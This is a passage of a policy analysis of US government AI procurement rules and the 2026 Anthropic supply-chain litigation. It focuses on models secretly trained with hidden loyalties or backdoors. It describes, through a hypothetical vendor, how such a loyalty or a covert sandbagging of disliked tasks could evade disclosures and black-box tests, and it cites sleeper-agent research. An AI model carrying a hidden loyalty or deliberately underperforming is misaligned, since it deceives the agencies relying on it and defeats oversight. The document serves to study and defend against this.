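The ban in section 1532 is the only provision that clearly treats a developer as a possible source of the threat, and it applies based on the developer's nationality. The act treats American developers mainly as companies with valuable technology that others might steal or sabotage. If an American developer's leaders had built a loyalty into a model, strong protection of the weights might even help preserve that loyalty, because fewer people could examine or change the weights.

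The department can take a broader view without a new law. The stated purpose of the section 1513 framework is to reduce risks to the department "from the use of such technologies", and a planted loyalty is such a risk. Congress also required the framework to cover all relevant aspects of security, not only the listed examples. The department could therefore require outside inspection of training data, on the ground that the supplier itself may have poisoned it. A contractor would probably reply that the section is about theft and tampering, and that a company cannot tamper with its own product. Both readings fit the text, so the DFARS wording will matter a great deal.

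### Deadlines and implementation

Some of the act's deadlines passed in 2026, but the department still has years of work to do.

| Task | Section | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the model assessment team | 1533 | June 1, 2026 |
| Develop and carry out the AI security policy | 1512 | June 16, 2026 |
| Update Congress on the contractor security framework | 1513 | June 16, 2026 |
| Report to Congress on AI security practices | 1512 | August 31, 2026 |
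| Complete the assessment framework | 1533 | June 1, 2027 |
| Finish assessing major AI systems | 1533 | January 1, 2028 |
| Complete the security framework and contractor requirements | 1513 | None |

It is unclear whether the department met its 2026 deadlines. The report and the status update go to congressional committees, and the act does not require the department to publish them, so the department may have delivered them without announcing it. In July, Basumallik and colleagues listed the June date for the update but did not report whether Congress had received it. As of June 30, they had found no public sign that the separate steering committee existed, although the deadline to establish it was April 1.

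The department does not appear to have proposed a DFARS rule under section 1513 by early December 2026. In May it proposed a different DFARS rule, on foreign ownership and control of contractors. According to the law firm Pillsbury, that rule would affect more than 37,000 companies and other entities, nearly 20 times as many as before. The rule could help the department learn who owns an AI vendor, but it carries out a provision of the 2020 defense act and does not cover model training.

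Such requirements can take years to reach contractors. The proposed ownership rule came more than six years after the 2020 act. CMMC also began with a provision in that act, and the department did not finalize it until the fall of 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). If the AI requirements take as long as CMMC did, contractors will not have to follow them until late 2031.

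### The case for the act and the contractors' worry

Supporters can point out that the act speeds up AI adoption while paying at least some attention to the risks. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes it as less focused solely on speed than President Trump's AI Action Plan. The department's purchasing power could also extend the benefits beyond the military. Crowell & Moring expects the requirements to influence security standards in the general market. A developer that starts logging changes to its training data for the Pentagon will probably do the same for its civilian models.

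The annual cycle is another advantage because Congress can return to a subject and tighten the rules, as it did with autonomous weapons. The 2024 act required briefings on changes to the Pentagon's policy, the 2025 act required annual reports on its use, and the 2026 act required notice whenever the department waives it. Congress could treat AI assessments the same way, starting with a broad mandate and requiring tests for hidden loyalties once the department has learned to conduct them. This depends on lawmakers following up, as Senator Jim Banks did in March 2026 when he asked the department for a briefing on its plans for the steering committee.

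Contractors have reason to worry about cost and delay. Crowell & Moring reports that many were unprepared for CMMC even after years of notice, and it advises AI companies to follow the new requirements closely from the start. Small firms may find it especially hard to pay for protection comparable to that of a national security system. Delay could also hurt the department if its staff had to use older models while waiting for a security review.

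The cost objection is strongest against protecting a model's weights from the most capable foreign hackers, which may require new facilities and constant monitoring. It is weaker against keeping training records, because a developer can record changes automatically during training, and many of those records help its own engineers find mistakes. Having an outsider inspect the records would cost more and raise concerns about trade secrets, but the department could reserve full inspections for its most sensitive uses. Section 1513 allows this because it requires the framework to be proportionate to risk.

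Waiting also hurts both developers and the department, because developers are training models now without knowing which records the department will eventually want. The department could reduce this problem by publishing a short list of records to keep, well before it finishes the full framework.

### The bill for fiscal year 2027

Congress had not passed the fiscal year 2027 defense authorization act as of early December 2026. The House approved its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a separate bill in June. On July 14, the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to end debate on whether to take up that bill, short of the number needed.

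According to Brown of the law firm Wiley, the House draft would create a Defense Department program to report, track, analyze and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The program could combine reports from many users, which M-26-04 does not require. The combined reports might show that a model had repeatedly given odd advice about the same supplier at different bases. The committee versions also contain provisions on competition in AI purchasing and on the large-scale use of AI agents, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

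Both bills would presume that the government may use technical data delivered by contractors for its own purposes, and a contractor that wanted tighter limits would need clear and convincing evidence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) that this would overturn existing intellectual property rules. If the change applied to an AI developer's training documentation, the department might find it easier to share that documentation with an outside auditor. But the presumption covers only delivered data, so a developer could still withhold training records that its contract does not require it to deliver.

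On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward combining the defense bill with a temporary spending measure (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Thune said the defense bill had "come together" in a way that should allow it to pass as part of a larger package. Government funding was due to run out on December 11, and the parties were still negotiating over military funding and operations against Iran.

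## Defense Department guidance, contract terms and supply-chain powers

The Defense Department has not yet written the contractor requirements that section 1513 of the 2026 defense act calls for. Until it does, it relies on its own guidance, the contract terms it can negotiate, and two laws that let it exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk. Both laws cover the risk that someone may "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into a system. That phrase may be the closest federal procurement law comes to mentioning hidden behavior explicitly.

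The department used both laws to exclude Anthropic in March 2026, after the company refused to drop two public limits on military use of its models. A senior official also warned that Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors, but the department offered no evidence that it did. A federal court in California set aside one of the exclusions in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

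### Guidance for officials and terms for vendors

The department advises program officials through its Responsible AI Toolkit and its guidance on testing generative AI and on AI cybersecurity risk. A vendor has to follow these documents only if a program office writes the relevant parts into a contract. One official might cite the cybersecurity guidance to justify requiring a log of changes to training data, while another might buy the same model without asking for one.

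In an AI strategy memorandum dated January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed department staff to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract to buy AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He also demanded "objectively truthful" models, a phrase that resembles OMB's truth-seeking principle and similarly does little to prevent misleading omissions.

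| Document or power | Whom it directs | When it affects a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Toolkit, testing guidance and cybersecurity guidance | Program offices, as advice | If an office writes parts of it into a contract |
| January 2026 strategy memorandum | Department officials, as an order | When the vendor signs the "any lawful use" term |
| October 2026 templates for M-26-04 | Purchasing officials, as an order | When the vendor signs a contract based on them |
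| Supply-chain exclusion | The department and its contractors | Immediately, without the vendor's consent |

The "any lawful use" term defines what the department may do with a model but gives it no information about how the developer trained the model. A developer could accept the term and deliver a model with a hidden loyalty without breaking any promise about permitted uses. The term might still help testers if a developer's usage policy forbids attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, because the department could argue that adversarial testing is a lawful use and that the policy no longer applies to it.

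### Two laws for excluding a supplier

The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, began as a provision of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2011. Congress feared that a globalized technology industry had left military systems open to attack, so it let the defense secretary exclude suppliers from national security systems. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It gives agency heads a similar power over a broader range of information technology, according to the opening of the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

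| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Same |
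| Notice | Congressional committees, with a discussion of less intrusive measures | The supplier, with a chance to respond, though an urgent need can delay both |
| Court review | A district court reviewed the Anthropic designation | D.C. Circuit only, on a petition filed within 60 days |

Suppose a developer secretly trains a model to leave evidence against one company out of intelligence summaries. The department does not want that function, and the developer introduced it to deceive. Section 3252 also requires that the conduct threaten to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system, and silently dropping documents degrades a summarizer. Section 4713 has a similar list that ends with "manipulate" instead of "degrade", which fits this example even better.

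Both laws cover the risk that someone may plant such a function, without requiring proof that anyone already has. This suits a threat that is hard to detect. Neither law sets a minimum amount of evidence, but the agency head must put the required findings in writing. For section 3252, the department's regulations also call for a joint recommendation from specified officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

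The definitions cover the product as well as the supplier's intentions. An outsider who poisons a developer's training data could count as the "adversary" or the "person", so an honest developer could in principle lose its defense business because someone else tampered with its model.

FASCSA has a separate interagency process for excluding suppliers, but section 4713 let Hegseth act alone for his department. Section 3252 was largely untested against a company willing to contest a designation publicly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reported that no company had ever been publicly designated under section 3252 and described court review under the statute as very limited.

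### Two limits on the use of Claude

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic was one of the four AI companies that signed agreements with the department in 2025.

Throughout this period, Anthropic's contractual usage policy for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the policy, according to evidence that the government did not dispute in the California case.

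In fall 2025, the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

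Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that many other vendors to the department had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

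Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He also barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He issued the formal determination on March 3, relying on both laws. On March 5, the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

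Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commercial activity. They also told the court that the section 3252 designation left contractors free to use Claude for work outside the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a post by the law firm Wiley. A contractor could also use Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system.

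That last concession leaves a large gap if the fear is a hidden function in the model. A tampered model could insert a vulnerability into the software it writes, as the "sleeper agent" models did in the 2024 experiment, and the vulnerability would enter the system even if the model did not. The lawyers said the department could forbid this use of Claude by other means, but not under the designation.

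### The claim of hidden biases and backdoors

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum on March 2. He was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote that the department would be operating a black box, controlled by a hostile party, that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". He also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation.

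Michael cited Anthropic's conduct as well as its technology. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Media reports described the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor as Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

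Anthropic answered the technical claims with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. They made four points that the government did not rebut in California:

- Once the department or its contractor has deployed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down.
- A deployed model does not change on its own. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it.
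- The department and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it.
- Anthropic does not perform or supervise those tests.

The government then changed its argument. On March 17, Michael still said that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates, and government lawyers eventually argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. They conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model, but said the company was different because the department could no longer trust it.

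The fear of a poisoned update is technically reasonable. Even a model that never changes after delivery will keep any loyalty that its developer trained into it. The department's testers use prompts that resemble real tasks and compare the answers with those of other models and of people. Lamerton and Roger showed that this kind of black-box testing can miss a planted loyalty. The same risk applies to the models the department buys from Anthropic's competitors, so it is a stronger reason to inspect every developer's training than to exclude one developer.

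The department also audited the Anthropic technology it already had for malicious or unintended intrusions. Its lawyers did not claim that the audit found any wrongdoing.

Some commentators took the reliability concern seriously. In an early analysis, Lawfare granted that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues" for the government, but thought the designation went beyond the statute. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief on the department's side, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential product. His argument does not depend on a hidden function, because a commander who needs a tool is no better off for having been told in advance that it would refuse.

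### The California ruling

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had violated section 3252, which she read as directed at "covert acts or hacks", not at a vendor's public position on contract terms.

Under that reading, the statute mainly covers concealed functions. A developer that secretly trained a military model to be loyal to a particular person or group would be a much better candidate for designation than one that publicly refused a contract term.

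Lin also observed that many defense technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into their products undetected, so the government needed an "articulable basis" for suspecting that Anthropic in particular would do so. She found none. Months of cordial negotiations and one executive's question did not make sabotage likely. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

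This standard protects vendors from arbitrary exclusion, but it can be hard to meet when a real threat is well hidden. An agency would probably need a whistleblower, suspicious documents in the training data, or an audit that compared how the model treats different companies or countries. Few agencies currently have contracts that would give them evidence from the training data.

Lin relied partly on the department's own testing. The government had not explained why tests before deployment would miss hidden biases or vulnerabilities, and it had introduced no evidence to counter Anthropic's account of the tests. Her conclusion was based on what the parties presented in court and should not reassure a buyer that such tests work. Government lawyers could have cited the research on hidden objectives, but it would have raised the same doubts about the department's other models.

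The procedural failures were simpler. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contains no discussion of any, and his letters to congressional committees omitted the required discussion of them. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was also negotiating with Anthropic, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence. An independent assessor might have noticed before the designation that Anthropic could not access a deployed model.

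Lin criticized the lack of advance notice for a similar reason, since Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding. But delaying notice can be justified when the concern is a concealed function, because a dishonest developer might use the time to alter its training records. Lin accepted that an emergency can justify acting before giving notice, but she found that the department had not shown one, since it controlled when it would deploy any future model.

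Her ruling did not require the department to buy from Anthropic. It could still choose another vendor and end its contracts by lawful means.

### The appeals court ruling

The challenge under section 4713 went directly to the D.C. Circuit because Congress gave that court exclusive review. In April, the court declined to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, but acknowledged that the petition raised "novel and difficult questions" (order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The opacity of language models came up at the May hearing, where Judge Neomi Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

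The court ruled for the department on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, focused on the word "manipulate" in section 4713. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), he took it to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a supplier's conduct can meet the definition without a bad motive.

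Katsas found the manipulation in Claude's training. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into the model, and the D.C. Circuit noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. One case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Lin had given the incident little weight because Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem and nobody suspected malice.

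The majority also was not persuaded by the fact that Anthropic has no remote "kill switch". The company reshapes Claude's behavior in each new version, and Katsas wrote that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". He also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

The majority treated any error over advance notice as harmless. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, and Hegseth considered the company's response before refusing on June 3 to change his decision. On free speech, the majority concluded that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation.

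Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the neighboring terms, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about.

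Although the two courts reached different results, they disagreed more directly about why the department had acted than about the statutes. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, whose narrower definition requires an adversary and refers to subverting a system. On motive, Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the department's action.

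### The position in December 2026

The section 4713 exclusion remains in force, so the department may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling against the section 3252 designation remains in effect too. She also held that agencies acted unlawfully when they carried out Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products.

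On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the September decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the petition because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

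The government has also treated Anthropic inconsistently outside court. In April 2026, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency was already deploying it, and found this hard to reconcile with a genuine fear that Anthropic would sabotage its models.

### Disclosed limits and concealed functions

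The dispute began with two restrictions that Anthropic had written into its contracts and defended in public. Under ordinary purchasing rules, a buyer that dislikes a seller's terms can already buy from someone else. A concealed function is harder to avoid this way, because the buyer does not know there is anything to reject. The exclusion laws are most useful if someone discovers the function and the agency has to remove the product quickly from many contractors' systems.

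If the majority's reading stands, that removal will be easier because an agency that finds a planted loyalty will not have to prove who planted it or why. This would help when the developer blames a rogue employee, or when its leaders sincerely believe the loyalty serves the country.

Katsas's definition is too broad to single out dangerous models. Developers commonly train language models to refuse some requests, and each refusal denies the user a function, so almost any commercial model could present a supply-chain risk. The main limit is then the agency head's judgment about necessity. Henderson warned that the company replacing Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation.

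The ruling may also discourage candor. Suppose two developers do not want their models used for mass surveillance. One writes the restriction into its contract, and the other quietly trains its model to do such work badly. Both manipulate a function under the majority's definition, but only the first has disclosed a restriction the department can object to. The second could face worse consequences if the department finds out, perhaps including a fraud case, but it has a fair chance of escaping detection with current tests.

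Pressing vendors to accept the same terms will not produce better evidence about their models. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. In an internal memo that the press later published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he was criticizing a competitor in the middle of a dispute. The dispute was about safeguards on how models are used. If the department also wants evidence of training integrity, it has to negotiate for that separately with whichever company it chooses.

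The exclusion laws give the department some leverage for that bargaining. Before using them, an agency head must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, so officials who suspect a concealed function have a reason to try some of those measures first. They could ask the developer for its training logs, have an outside auditor screen the data for planted examples, or keep using a version they have tested while someone examines the new one. A developer has to cooperate only if its contract requires it. But if it refused to let even a cleared auditor see the records, officials would have a more specific ground for distrust than the one the department gave for excluding Anthropic.

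## The rules compared: one hypothetical vendor taken through all of them

Ostrand is a hypothetical American company that develops and sells a language model. Its majority owner also controls several other businesses. On the owner's orders, a few engineers trained the model to protect those businesses, for instance by leaving out evidence against them when it summarizes documents. The model does this only in some circumstances and otherwise works well. Ostrand's sales and compliance staff do not know that the model was trained this way.

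In December 2026, two agencies buy the model. A civilian department orders an assistant for all its staff through Ostrand's Federal Supply Schedule contract with GSA. A Defense Department office signs its own contract for a tool that summarizes intelligence reports.

### The civilian purchase

M-26-04 requires the department to request four items in its solicitation, and Ostrand can supply them all without making a false statement. Its model card truthfully lists public websites, licensed text and examples by its own staff as training data. None of the four items requires Ostrand to say whether anyone trained the model to favor a particular party, so the card can leave this out.

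The department could use OMB's optional list to ask Ostrand about training steps that affect how factual the model's answers are. A truthful reply would reveal the loyalty, but Ostrand's compliance staff would probably pass the question to the engineers, who would describe only the ordinary steps. The department would then have a false written statement to use against Ostrand later, but no sign yet that it was false.

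The contract must also cover the Unbiased AI Principles. Ostrand could promise political neutrality with some justification, since loyalty to a business owner is probably not a partisan or ideological judgment, but a promise of truthful, objective answers would be false. Because Ostrand is an American company, it would satisfy OMB's preference for American AI and GSA's terms on foreign control.

M-25-22 requires the department to test the model before the award, to the greatest extent practicable. The model would probably pass a general test of its summaries. A tester who looked up Ostrand's owner could design a better test, using pairs of documents that differ only in whether they name one of the owner's companies or a competitor. This is the department's first real chance to find the loyalty, but a narrow loyalty would be hard to find, since Lamerton and Roger's auditors usually failed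 even when they knew whom the model favored.

Even a clear pattern of favoritism would not prove that anyone had planted it. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 sometimes consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions, according to Forethought. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. Ostrand could offer the same explanation, and the department would need training records to check it.

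The FedRAMP review would not help. Ostrand could truthfully answer the assessor's questions about encryption and access, and the digital fingerprint of the weights would match because the loyal model is the one Ostrand meant to release.

GSA's clause gives the department another chance to test the assistant. The department can run its own automated benchmarks on the assistant as staff use it, and Ostrand must make best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces, according to Zava. The clause also takes precedence over a vendor's conflicting terms of service, as *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains, so Ostrand could not block the tests by citing a user agreement that forbids probing the model. If the department requests documents on the Unbiased AI Principles, Ostrand can send actual results from tests of political bias.

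Records of the assistant's work may be more revealing. Zava reports that the clause requires a summary of the intermediate actions a system records, including the sources it retrieved. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of complaints about contractors. The record might show that the assistant opened a complaint about one of the owner's companies that it left out of the summary. Few employees would check, but the department could use separate software to compare retrieved documents with finished summaries across thousands of requests and count the omissions by company. This would work only if the system records its retrievals and Ostrand does not control the separate software.

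Evidence could be lost when the contract ends. The clause requires Ostrand to permanently delete government data and custom developments, including the weights of any model copy fine-tuned (trained further) for the department, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This protects the department's data, but if the department suspected a hidden loyalty, it would need to order Ostrand to preserve the copy its staff had used.

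### The defense purchase

The intelligence tool is part of a national security system, so OMB's memoranda do not bind the defense office. GSA's clause does not apply either, because the office is contracting directly with Ostrand. The Pentagon's October 2026 templates may include requests like those in M-26-04, and Ostrand would answer them the same way.

The office must check that the model does not come from a banned foreign developer, and Ostrand can truthfully say that it doesn't. Ostrand can also accept the "any lawful use" term without hesitation. A company with a hidden loyalty has good reason to accept every such term, since a dispute might draw attention to its model.

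Security vetting might be more useful. If investigators listed the owner's other businesses, testers would have names to try. The department's usual comparison with other models could then reveal that only Ostrand's model had ignored a report. But the test would have to include a report about one of those businesses and, if the loyalty is narrow, recreate the circumstances that trigger it.

The office could ask for training logs under the department's cybersecurity guidance, but nothing yet requires it to. Section 1513 could eventually make such requests routine. Section 1533 may not help, even later, if the tool has too few users to count as a major system.

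Officials are also under pressure to buy quickly. Defense Secretary Hegseth said in his January 2026 strategy memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues. A presidential memorandum of June 5 gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to update their purchasing processes so they could rapidly adopt the most advanced models from multiple vendors. Speed leaves the office less time to examine Ostrand's training, although buying from several vendors would give it other models for comparison.

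The supply-chain laws would let the defense secretary exclude Ostrand if someone exposed the loyalty, but they would not help anyone find it.

### What each rule requires

In the table, "required" means the vendor must provide or allow something once the rule applies to a purchase. "Optional" means officials may choose to ask for it or act on it. "Silent" means the rule has no term on the point that would help with a hidden loyalty. The entries for section 1533 describe duties of the Defense Department, which may pass them on to vendors.

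| Rule | Disclosure about training | Promise about the model | Testing | Changes to the model | Consequences of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-18 (rescinded) | Required: training documentation, for department-wide generative AI | Silent | Required | Optional: notice of new features | Optional: return to earlier version |
| M-25-22 | Optional: development documentation | Silent | Required: access and time, but no set level of access | Optional: notice of new features | Optional: correction or return to earlier version |
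| Executive Order 14319 and M-26-04 | Required: a summary card | Required: both principles | Optional: vendor's own bias results | Optional: new disclosures | Required: decommissioning costs |
| GSA clause | Required on request: documents on the principles | Required: reasonable efforts toward objectivity | Required: vendor must allow automated tests | Required: notice if the model gets worse, and efforts to give access to its successor | Required: decommissioning costs, with a cap |
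| FedRAMP | Silent | Silent | Silent | Required: notice of a new model, usually afterwards | Silent |
| Defense Department guidance | Optional | Silent | Optional | Optional | Silent |
| Section 1513 | Silent until the department writes requirements | Silent until then | Silent until then | Silent until then | Silent until then |
| Section 1533 | Required in the framework due June 2027 | Silent | Required for major systems by January 2028 | Silent | Silent |
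| Supply-chain exclusion laws | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Optional: exclusion of the supplier |

None of the rules in force requires Ostrand to hand over training records or give anyone access to the model's weights. The required disclosures are summaries that Ostrand writes itself, and the required tests need only black-box access.

### A rogue employee plants the loyalty

Now suppose one engineer, hoping for a reward, secretly trained the model to favor the owner's businesses, and the owner doesn't know. Ostrand gives both agencies the same documents and promises as before, but this time in good faith. The agencies' tests are no more likely to find the loyalty than before.

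In this case, Ostrand would also want to find it. If an agency asked for a log of training changes, the company would have no reason to doctor the log, and it could screen all of its training data for examples that favor the owner. A buyer might therefore expose a rogue employee by asking a simple question, whereas a dishonest owner would answer the same question falsely.

The rules give Ostrand little reason to report what it finds. If the loyalty was already there when the department bought the model, Ostrand could argue that it had no change to report under GSA's clause. It could also argue that it had made every reasonable effort toward objectivity and so had no violation to report. Ostrand could even lose its defense business by reporting honestly, since the D.C. Circuit does not require a bad motive for exclusion. A better term would require vendors to report any tampering they discover,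 whenever it happened, and protect those that report promptly.

### A reseller supplies the model

If the civilian department buys from a reseller, it will have to rely on a company that knows almost nothing about the training. The reseller can pass on Ostrand's model card and truthfully say that it knows of no loyalty and, if asked, that it made no changes to the model. The department will learn that the reseller did not cause a problem, but not whether Ostrand did.

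The law firm Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) advises contractors to put the government's documentation requirements into their own contracts with developers. If Ostrand accepted such terms, it would owe the contractor answers about training. A large contractor might persuade Ostrand to accept them, but a small reseller probably could not.

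If a cloud company runs the model, GSA's clause may not bind Ostrand either. The defense office could have the same problem if it bought through an integrator, unless it negotiated directly with Ostrand for a statement.

### The loyalty arrives in an update

Suppose instead that Ostrand sells both agencies a clean model and adds the loyalty in a new version six months later. All the tests before the award were sound, but their results don't apply to the model the agencies now use.

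The civilian department may, however, have a clean version to compare with the suspect one, because the GSA clause now in force keeps the March draft's 30-day and 15-day overlap periods. Zava warns that the contractor's duty to make "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access.

Suppose the department asks each version to choose between 2,000 pairs of equally good bids, one from the owner's company and one from a competitor. The old version picks the owner's company 50 percent of the time and the new one 56 percent. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such comparisons, so the department should investigate. But if the loyalty affects only one pair in a thousand, about two answers would change, too few to notice.

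Ostrand could avoid the comparison by retraining the model under the same name and claiming that it had not replaced anything. It would then owe notice only if it identified a material change for the worse, and it would not admit to one. Any notice under FedRAMP would probably come after the change, and Ostrand might avoid giving it by describing the retraining as routine.

The timing would be worse if the department bought through a reseller. If Ostrand controlled the old model's retirement, the reseller would have to notify the department within five business days of hearing from Ostrand, and make best efforts to provide the new version as soon as it became available. The department might never have access to both versions at the same time.

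If the model ran on government or contractor servers that Ostrand could not reach, as Anthropic's models did, the defense office could keep using the old version until it had finished testing the new one, even if Ostrand objected.

### Signed statements about training

None of the rules requires an Ostrand officer to sign a statement about whether anyone trained the model to serve an undisclosed party. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne propose voluntary NIST security standards that would include several kinds of attestation, or proof that a claim about a model is true. One would prove that a customer is using the model version and system prompt the vendor claims, and another that the developer trained the model to follow a particular published specification of its behavior.

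The first would stop an intruder from swapping in a different model, but Ostrand's customers are getting exactly the version it meant to sell. The second would be much more useful, but it is harder to provide. The weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed fingerprint to check. Repeating the training normally produces different weights, so an outsider cannot easily use a second run to confirm the developer's account.

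Opponents can fairly object that no company can promise a model is free of hidden behavior when nobody has a reliable way to check. A promise about the company's own conduct avoids most of this objection. An officer could state that Ostrand had not, to its knowledge, trained the model to favor any undisclosed party, and could list everyone with authority to change the training data. That statement would still have been honest if Ostrand later discovered that a rogue employee had trained the model this way.

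The statement would not expose the loyalty by itself, because Ostrand's owner would have it signed anyway. But it would make lying riskier, because each engineer involved would know that the company had made a specific false statement to the government. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends making it easier for whistleblowers in national security work to speak to Congress. The two measures would work well together, since a whistleblower's account is easier to act on if it contradicts a signed document.

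### Inspecting the weights and data

Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box testing insufficient for national security and recommend combining white-box testing with audits of the training data. They also propose exercises in which government teams try to break into developers' systems and security firms try to corrupt the developers' models. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and another two or three would join in the second year. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for developers that build the most advanced models and hold federal contracts above a certain value.

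Those exercises would show whether Ostrand could catch an intruder or a rogue employee. They would do much less about the owner, who can order the security staff to ignore what they see. Forethought comes closer to addressing the original case by recommending that developers restrict even their own executives' access to the training process. The owner could still overrule the restrictions, but more people would have to know about it.

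The best argument against making inspection a condition of sale is that an inspector can't yet certify a model as clean. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), explains that engineers can trace the explicit rules in conventional software, but a neural network's behavior comes from up to trillions of learned numbers. Banerjee and Aarne concede that all their proposed defenses are "significantly underdeveloped". They cite research in which planted data escaped detection even though the defenders knew exactly what the attack was meant to do.

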